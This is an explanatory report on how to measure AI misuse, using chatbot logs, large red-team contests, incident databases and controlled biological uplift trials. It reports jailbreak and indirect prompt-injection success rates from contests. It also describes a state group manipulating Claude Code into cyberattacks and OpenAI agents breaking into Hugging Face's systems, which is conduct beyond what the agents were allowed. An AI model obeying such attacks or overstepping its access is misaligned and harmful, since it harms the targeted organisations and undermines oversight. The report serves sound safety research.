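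For the midterms, Anthropic reported that requests violating its election policies appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. If that share refers to the whole sample of 250,000, that is about five conversations. The process that produced the figure could then have wrongly flagged at most about five harmless conversations, so the main uncertainty is how many violations it missed. Even with perfect labels, five cases would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0006% to 0.005%.

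Classifiers can also be badly wrong about things that are much more common than misuse. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a researcher labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier found 78% of the conversations in which people were mainly expressing themselves, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there. The study treats the classifier's figure for the category as an upper bound, which is sensible when false positives are the main problem.

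### Checking both piles by hand

A better approach is two-phase sampling. The classifier first sorts all the conversations into flagged and unflagged. People then label a random sample from each pile, ideally without knowing which pile a conversation came from. The prevalence follows directly:

**true prevalence = flagged share × share of the flagged sample that is misuse + unflagged share × share of the unflagged sample that is misuse**

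This method measures the classifier's mistakes on the conversations the developer wants to know about. Error rates from another dataset may not apply to them.

Reviewing the flagged conversations takes little work. In the example, reviewers who checked 500 of the 1,090 would confirm about 41 as misuse, which points to 90 cases per million. Estimating misuse among the unflagged conversations is much harder, because only ten of almost a million involve it. Reviewers who read 5,000 of them would find no misuse about 95% of the time, and finding none wouldn't rule out several hundred missed cases per million. If they found one, it would count as about 200 cases, and the estimate would jump from 90 to 290 per million. Developers can reduce this problem by sampling more heavily from conversations that the classifier almost flagged, then giving each of those less weight in the calculation.

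Human review can change an estimate a great deal. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. After the researchers used human reviews to adjust for the model's errors, the estimate fell to 5.0% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.5%). If misuse of AI is thousands of times rarer, as Anthropic's election figure suggests, uncorrected estimates of it are even less trustworthy.

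Clio can help reviewers decide where to look. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers, cluster by cluster. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But the team treated the model's scores as correct, so this comparison can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

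Two-phase sampling also conflicts with the privacy rules that make large log studies acceptable. When Anthropic uses the tool for research, nobody reads the conversations, including its own staff. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that this makes errors hard to catch. Anthropic had outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude data.

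The wording of a question can also inflate the amount of harm an analysis finds. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. Researchers can avoid this by allowing "nothing notable" as an answer, or by first selecting conversations with a separate classifier.

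Anthropic's safety staff can read flagged conversations under strict controls, so the company can already check those. To check unflagged conversations, people would have to read those of ordinary users. Anthropic could ask users for permission, but people who plan to misuse a model are unlikely to give it.

### What the records leave out

Logs can't measure uplift, even with perfect labels, because there is no control group. They also can't easily show the effect of a new model. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. But the kind of people who left ratings may have changed too, and the researchers couldn't attribute the rise to any one cause. They had to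 use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time, which also restricts how far back anyone can reread the logs.

The record usually ends when the user leaves the conversation. Sharma and colleagues think they undercounted people who acted on distorted beliefs or advice, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. People who use a model to commit crimes have even less reason to report the outcome. Developers' published accounts of misuse sometimes trace what happened afterwards, but only for selected cases.

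Logs also give the number of conversations, while the release formula uses the number of people. Suppose 10,000 users have a million conversations and 100 of these involve misuse. The share of users who misuse the model is 1% if 100 different people had those conversations, but 0.01% if one person had them all. Repetition of this kind is common. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of public chat logs, 37.4% of the flagged messages were repeats, so confidence intervals that treat each message as independent are too narrow.

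Counting accounts solves only part of this, because one person can open many. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that companies use to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The number of banned accounts is an even worse guide to prevalence. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and its *Transparency Hub* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. This almost eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, better detection, or a few operators with huge numbers of accounts. The bans also cover breaches of other rules, such as those on which countries may use Claude.

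Some people who misuse AI disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. A classifier that judges each message separately will miss much of this. Anthropic's best reply is that Clio can find patterns across accounts that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case it grouped many requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed them.

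That reply works for large-scale abuse such as spam. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it can't establish a user's intent or prove that a harmful pattern is absent. Somebody could also split a project between models from different companies, so that no provider would see all of it. For biological weapons, where one capable person could matter more than a million spammers, logs are therefore much weaker evidence than their size suggests.

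People can avoid the logs by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. If Anthropic's records showed a fall in misuse, the people responsible might have moved to such a model. Anthropic is also concerned that companies have released copied models without safeguards strong enough for their abilities. A provider's logs are good evidence about its own service, which is what it needs to set its safeguards, but a regulator interested in the total harm from AI also needs evidence about models used elsewhere.

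Outsiders also have to trust the provider, which usually controls the data and decides what to publish. Anthropic tried to address this with a pilot in the spring of 2026, in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams could publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules. Anthropic also released the aggregate data and hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users without success.

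The pilot is better than asking the public to accept a company's own analysis. But none of the three teams set out to measure misuse, and none could check the model's labels against the conversations. Anthropic also edited or removed categories that covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study, mainly to hide how users had got around its safeguards. These changes would hardly affect a study of how people work with Claude, but the share of conversations they cover is more than a thousand times the rate Anthropic reported for election misuse. They also remove the details that an outsider would most want when estimating how many people get past the safeguards.

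## The case for large red-team competitions

To use the release formula, a developer has to estimate the share of would-be misusers who get past a model's safeguards. The developer's own logs are a poor basis for this estimate, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards may also evade the classifier that sorts the conversations. In a red-team competition, everyone is openly trying to break the model, so the organisers can count how many succeed.

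### Why a crowd finds more

An attacker needs to find only one flaw to get past a safeguard. Suppose a model has a flaw that one tester in 500 would find. If testers search independently, a hired team of ten has a 2% chance of finding it, while a crowd of 2,000 has a 98% chance.

A crowd also includes people nobody would have thought to hire. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. How well a safeguard holds can also depend on the language. In one test described in IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), a Singapore government publication, participants took 1.09 hours to break a model in English but broke it instantly in Khmer. A team that worked only in English would have greatly overrated that safeguard.

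The usual alternative to a competition is to run a fixed set of known attacks, which is cheap but soon out of date. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to each target. Contestants do the same. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that recent adaptive attacks of this kind easily beat defences for which an attack success rate of 0% had been reported.

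Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* promises that the company's crowd will find weaknesses a client's internal team can't. Gray Swan sells this service, and the contests' headline results don't test the claim, since that would require a hired team to attack the same models. The results do show that a few people find a large share of the weaknesses. A small team of those people might do almost as well as the crowd, but a developer would need something like a contest to identify them.

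### Three competitions

The best-known early contest took place at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight companies whose models people could attack, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The organisers' summary, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, describes 21 challenges over two and a half days. The three top scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Entrants had 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. The summary gives an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but its totals give 42.3%, perhaps because some submissions had yet to be graded.

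In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest on AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Prizes totaled $171,800. AI judges made the first ruling on each submission, and government experts could review it on appeal. Entrants have little reason to appeal when an AI judge wrongly counts their attempt as a success, so these mistakes would tend to remain in the total.

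Hazard Hunt, which Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November, appears to be the largest contest of 2026 by number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 4,508 entrants, 26 models and 5.7 million attempts. The model broke a rule in 157,308 of those attempts.

| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Breaks | Breaks as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | 15.5% |
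| Agent contest, 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Hazard Hunt, 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million messages | 157,308 | 2.8% |

Models have probably become much harder to break, but the figures in the last column can't establish this, because the tasks, the entrants and what counted as an attempt all changed. Models also differ widely within a single contest. In Hazard Hunt, the rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

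### Per attempt, per person and per model

Hazard Hunt can yield three different success rates. Attackers succeeded in 2.8% of attempts. Of the 4,508 people who entered, 1,179 (26%) broke at least one model. All 24 models (100%) that Gray Swan ranked failed at least once.

The rate per attempt is useful for comparing models in the same contest, and it indicates how many failed attempts an attacker is likely to leave in the developer's logs before succeeding. The rate per person is closest to the share in the release formula, although the people are contestants and not misusers. The rate per model shows whether anyone can break a model at all. Someone nearly always can, so it helps to count how many different harmful actions entrants got each model to carry out. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate of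 13 models, but entrants still got it to carry out 13 of 37 harmful actions at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, carried out all 37.

The time it takes to break each model is also informative, because a rate of 100% per model would hide differences in how long they took. Gray Swan had 631 participants in its first contest, in 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that some open models broke within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but could usually be broken within about a day.

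Even a rate "per attempt" depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 breaks in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. But entrants asked for a ruling on only 67,634 of those attempts, generally after seeing the model's response, and 12.8% of these were breaks. For the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues report rates of 3.4% per attempt and 12.7% per user session.

A small study can look alarming for the same reason. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants made 82 attempts to elicit harmful output, and 52 (63%) succeeded. But each attempt was a whole conversation, averaging 6.7 turns, so the success rate per turn was about 9%. That is still higher than in Hazard Hunt, but the models and tasks were different.

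### How effort adds up

A low rate per attempt offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with this probability:

**chance of at least one break = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With a 0.1% chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts all fail 37% of the time, so the attacker gets through 63% of the time.

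| Attempts | Chance of a break at 0.1% per attempt | Chance of a break at 0.01% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If the safeguard is made ten times stronger, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps much more if the developer also bans people who keep trying. If the developer closed each account after 20 failures, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt would have a 2% chance of success with each account, and would need about 50 accounts for a 63% chance. Contestants can usually fail thousands of times without losing access, so their results are weak evidence of how well bans work.

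The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but one person's attempts rarely are. They draw on the same skill and often the same idea, and rewording a bad idea may not help. Suppose 10% of attackers have a 1% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts each, almost all of the skilled attackers have succeeded, so about 10% of all attackers get through instead of 63%. Learning has the opposite effect, since a person who studies each failure may improve with every attempt.

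Hazard Hunt shows that the simple calculation can be badly wrong. Its entrants made an average of about 1,260 attempts each. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who made that many would almost certainly succeed at least once, but 74% of entrants never did. Many of them probably gave up after a few messages, and many were probably much less skilled than the winners, so the averages don't describe either group well.

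Other contests show the same concentration. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023) reports that a Stanford student entered the DEF CON contest five times and took two of the four winning scores.

Entrants also reuse successful attacks. Some prizes in the 2025 contest rewarded the number of breaks, so a person with one good attack had a reason to try it on as many models and scenarios as possible. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers had removed exact duplicates against the same model and scenario, but an attack with slightly different wording still counted as a new break. The total of 62,000 breaks therefore represents far fewer separate weaknesses.

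Reusing attacks makes the totals less informative but increases the danger. Once someone shares a working attack, people with no skill can copy it, and the share who get past the safeguards can jump until the developer fixes the weakness. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from their contest and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With 10 to 100 attempts per task, most models broke their rules on nearly every task. But Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often failed when they repeated it on the same model, so some recorded breaks were partly luck.

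All this makes the contests much smaller as statistical samples than they look. When attempts by the same person tend to have similar results, a standard approximation gives the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information:

**effective attempts = attempts / (1 + (attempts per person − 1) × correlation)**

The 464 people in Dziemian and colleagues' contest made an average of about 585 attempts each. If the correlation between attempts by the same person were only 0.05, the 271,588 attempts would be worth about 9,000 independent ones, and confidence intervals should be more than five times as wide as those calculated by treating every attempt as independent. The published interval for one type of agent, 4.68% to 4.96%, appears not to include this correction. For questions about people, such as what share of attackers would succeed, the sample size is 464, about three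 times that of the Active Site laboratory trial.

### Who enters, and what they win for

Those 464 people chose to enter, so they weren't a random sample of the people who might misuse a model. Contests also reward entrants for any break that meets the rules. In the release formula, a contest sets the share of people who try to 100%, so its results show what is possible with effort, but not how often misuse occurs.

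The pool of entrants also changes. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical expertise than attacking chatbots, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. In October 2026 Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes, with Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. If the success rate falls from one contest to the next, the models may have become harder to attack, or the best attackers may not have entered.

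It is also unclear whether contestants do better or worse than real misusers. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs public tests of AI, reports in a press release that 14,959 people tried to break a single agent and five succeeded, about one in 3,000. Participants sent an average of only four or five messages each. The agent may have been very hard to break, or almost everyone may have lost interest. A person planning a serious crime would have more reason to persist than entrants in the 2025 contest, whose prize fund came to about $86 per entrant. Real attackers may also have better tools. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI has trained a red-teaming model that succeeds more often than human red-teamers, so even a large crowd may not find the worst case.

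Some contests study a threat other than misuse by the user. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the model break its rules. In an indirect attack, an outsider plants instructions in material that somebody else's agent will read. Zou and colleagues found that direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. For a developer worried about users who ask for help with a weapon, the 5.7% is the relevant figure, and the overall rate of 12.7% would be misleading. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied had only indirect attacks, gave attackers more information than usual, and ran without the extra filters that some developers use. Its organisers describe the rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, and warn against reading them as real-world attack frequencies.

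A break also doesn't show that the output would help anyone do harm. At DEF CON, people could score by getting a model to do arithmetic incorrectly or invent a mountain range. Gray Swan has since developed more relevant tests, which measure how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeed. In the biological test, the chance of a break on a single attempt was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. We would still need a controlled trial to find out whether the answers improve what a person can do.

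Zou and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that contests are unrepresentative. They argue that even a low success rate is concerning, because a single successful attack can compromise an entire system. On this view, a safeguard has to withstand the worst case, so a contest should look for the most capable attackers instead of typical ones. The argument is persuasive for biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, but less so for everyday fraud, where the total harm depends on how many people get past the safeguards and how often.

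Even for weapons, the worst case for the safeguards affects only one factor in the formula, the share of people who get past them. In the invented example with 100 million users, 20% of those who tried succeeded. If a contest persuaded the developer to assume that everyone who tried would succeed, the estimate of harm would rise fivefold. The estimates of how many people try and how much help they get could each be off by much more.

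## The case for incident records

Trials and contests show what people could do with a model, and logs show what they asked it for. Incident records describe harm that happened to real victims, so researchers using them don't have to guess how closely volunteers resemble criminals.

A single case can also refute a claim that something can't be done. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, the company's coding tool, into targeting large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first documented large-scale cyberattack with minimal human intervention. After that, it was very hard to argue that AI could help with only parts of an attack. A trial in which every volunteer fails can't prove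 that a task is impossible, because the next person might succeed.

The refutation is only as good as the evidence for the case. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, accepts alleged harms and near misses, so an entry may describe an accusation that nobody has tested. Courts have tested others. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the case of a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, for which a British court convicted him. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.)

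### Three trackers

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

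According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. A hazard can be remote from any harm, as with a recent forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years.

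The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and finds no cases of its own. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels of severity. Severity is hard to rate, even for people. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two experts rated the severity of the same ten incidents, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

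| Tracker | Source of cases | Who selects or classifies them | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | ID numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Language models | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) |

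The MIT figure comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which also gives a total of 5,499 reports on those incidents, or about four per incident.

The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, but much of the gap comes from hazards and duplicates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the two collections with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. After removing duplicates and OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to actual harm, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

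### What the reports describe

Incident records can show how people misuse AI and why. In an early analysis, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google studied 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. Nearly nine in ten involved people using AI's ordinary abilities, often to imitate a real person, and most needed little technical skill. The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), make money (21%) and commit fraud (18%).

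Marchal and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of cases, but their counts add up to 249 for 191 cases, so a case that combined several tactics seems to count more than once. Those counts include three entries for cyberattacks and none for biological weapons. A developer that tested only for help with weapons would have missed most of the misuse that reporters found. The models involved are now long out of date, and the researchers warned at the time that covert or less dramatic misuse might not have reached the press.

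A newer analysis, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), covers the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under sexual imagery. Another 11 involved AI agents or cybersecurity, though some of these were malfunctions with no misuse.

Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. The search found cases that the international media had largely ignored, but it also more than doubled the number of political entries. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

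### Developers' case reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish reports of misuse they have found on their own services. Like case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes a single patient, these can show that a kind of misuse happens and how, but not how often.

Incident records can also show how misuse changes over time. Mengesha and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI and Google mostly described attackers using AI to save time on familiar work, such as writing deceptive emails. In 2025 Google reported the first malicious software with a language model built into it, and Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign.

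Larger collections of these cases have the same weaknesses. Anthropic gave the telecoms company Verizon data on 793 people or groups that had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median person or group had sought help with about 15 distinct attack techniques. Verizon still concluded that AI mainly automates and scales up known methods. Like logs, the data can't show how many of the 793 would have managed without Claude.

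The number 793 also depends on how hard Anthropic looked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure AI agents, points out that companies' disclosures vary with how much they invest in detection and include harms they prevented.

### Why a count can rise

The journalist Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 one by October. Mengesha and colleagues explain why such figures are ambiguous. A raw count combines three things:

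**recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded**

A rate can't be calculated from the count alone because the number of uses is missing. In this invented example, the recorded count doubles in four ways.

| Change from the first year | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Actual incidents | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
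| More use | 20 million | 100 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| More harm per use | 10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More use and reporting, less harm per use | 20 million | 50 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

In the last row, AI has become twice as safe per use, but someone who saw only the recorded incidents would think the problem had doubled.

Incident databases probably record a small share of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, one in 64 would be recorded.

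The filters also favour dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who talk to the press over slow or scattered harm in other languages. Successful misuse can be especially hard to detect, because the victim of a good scam may never learn that AI was involved, or that there was a scam. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the US complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. The people recorded misusing AI in incident databases may therefore be less competent, on average, than those whose misuse goes unrecorded.

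Duplicate entries inflate incident counts. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event's entry for four days, so coverage of a lawsuit months later can create a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

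They then estimated the denominator from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. US conversations in which users sought support over self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful responses fell from 60% to 33%, while the number of entries rose almost tenfold. These estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. They put the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen at only 59%.

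Deliberate misuse is harder still, because attackers don't announce their attempts, and failed attacks often go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried the same method on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms, they could not tell whether the rate of harm had risen or fallen.

The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that public interest in AI produces more reports at first, but that journalists lose interest as incidents become routine, and that this second effect is probably much stronger. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share compares incidents with media attention, not with AI use.

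### Estimating what nobody recorded

If two databases cover the same kind of incident, their overlap can help estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one database holds 200 incidents and another holds 150, with 30 in common. The second database has found 30 of the first one's 200, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 1,000:

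**estimated total = entries in first × entries in second / entries in both = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000**

Together the databases hold 320 different incidents, so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 700 to 1,260 for the total, but this interval accounts only for chance.

The calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This assumption fails when both databases rely on the same newspapers. Suppose there were 5,000 incidents and newspapers covered 1,000 of them. If one database picked up 20% of the covered incidents and the other independently picked up 15%, they would again hold 200 and 150, with 30 in common. The estimate of 1,000 would be correct for the incidents newspapers covered but leave out the other 4,000. Famous cases make the underestimate worse,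 because they tend to enter both databases and increase the overlap.

The MIT tracker is the extreme case because it takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Comparing complete copies of the two would therefore give an overlap of 100% and an estimate that no incidents were missing.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. If researchers failed to recognise ten of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language models to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. That rule is sensible for a database but would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

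More elaborate versions can allow for some of the dependence between sources. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimated that records captured 62% to 81% of deaths but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, which suggests that larger disasters were more likely to be recorded. For AI misuse, a useful second source would be independent of the press, such as insurance claims or complaints to the police.

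### Signals and tests

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that lack a denominator. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them suspected side effects, and analysts look for signals, meaning side effects that come up unusually often for one drug. One common measure compares shares of reports:

**reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the side effect / share of other drugs' reports that mention it**

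If liver damage appears in 5% of the reports on one drug and 1% of those on others, the ratio is 5. An analyst can calculate this without knowing how many people took each drug. But the ratio can't show that the drug caused the damage. News coverage may have prompted extra reports, or patients on the drug may already have had weaker livers. Researchers use controlled studies to test whether the drug is the cause.

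Incident records could serve the same purpose for AI. If cyberattacks made up 10% of the reports about one model and 2% of those about others, the difference would be worth investigating. The model might give attackers more help, or its developer might be better at catching them. A controlled trial could test the first explanation.

Misuse is harder to track than side effects because patients usually want their doctors to know about a side effect, while criminals hide what they have done. Incident reports also come too late for some decisions. A model that hasn't been released has no public record of misuse, and the first report of misuse involving a biological weapon could come after a catastrophe.

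### What the law requires

Companies disclose few incidents on their own. US securities law requires listed companies to report risks that matter to investors, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 incidents. AI-specific laws are now adding disclosure duties, but these are narrow.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, will not take effect before December 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU has no mandate to combine the reports or make them public. California's law applies to a handful of leading developers, covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and doesn't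 require public disclosure either.

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. This was not misuse, because the agents were not carrying out a person's criminal plan, but a similar break-in by a criminal could also fall below the threshold. GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses too. For misuse, this would add some of the failed attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

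Neither law gives the public a denominator for calculating incident rates. Crash reports for self-driving cars in the US show why one matters. Companies must report certain crashes, and reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the distance driven had more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per mile had fallen by about 40%. The crash reports alone would have suggested that the cars were becoming more dangerous. The researchers had to piece the mileage together from industry figures because the reporting rule covered only crashes.

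## What a small sample can and cannot detect

In a controlled trial, researchers know exactly how many people attempted the task, which incident records don't show. But that number is usually small, and four early studies of AI and biology all found no statistically significant difference between the groups. How much such a result should reassure a developer depends on how small an effect the study could have detected.

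### Two null results from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND experiment in which 12 teams of three played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, for up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. In each scenario, one team chosen at random had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

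The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the AI teams 3.30. The P value was 0.64, so a gap this large would not be unusual if the AI made no difference. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack.

The scores support a weaker conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from about −1.2 points to +0.8 by a standard calculation. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the AI had raised the average score by about 1.4 points, from 3.5 to 4.9. The 36 participants produced only 12 plans, four of them from the control group. One control team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and excluding that team would widen the AI teams' deficit from 0.22 points to 0.40.

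Three extra teams, all with access to AI and working on the same scenario, show how much scores depended on who was in a team. Two of them knew little about biology or AI and scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, skilled at getting round safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score may be too high, because its plan did not go through the group review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the spread is far larger than the 0.22-point difference between the main groups, and Mouton and colleagues think that team composition mattered more than access to AI. With so few teams, random assignment can easily put most of the strong ones in the same group.

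OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five research tasks, each covering a stage in making a biological threat. People with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

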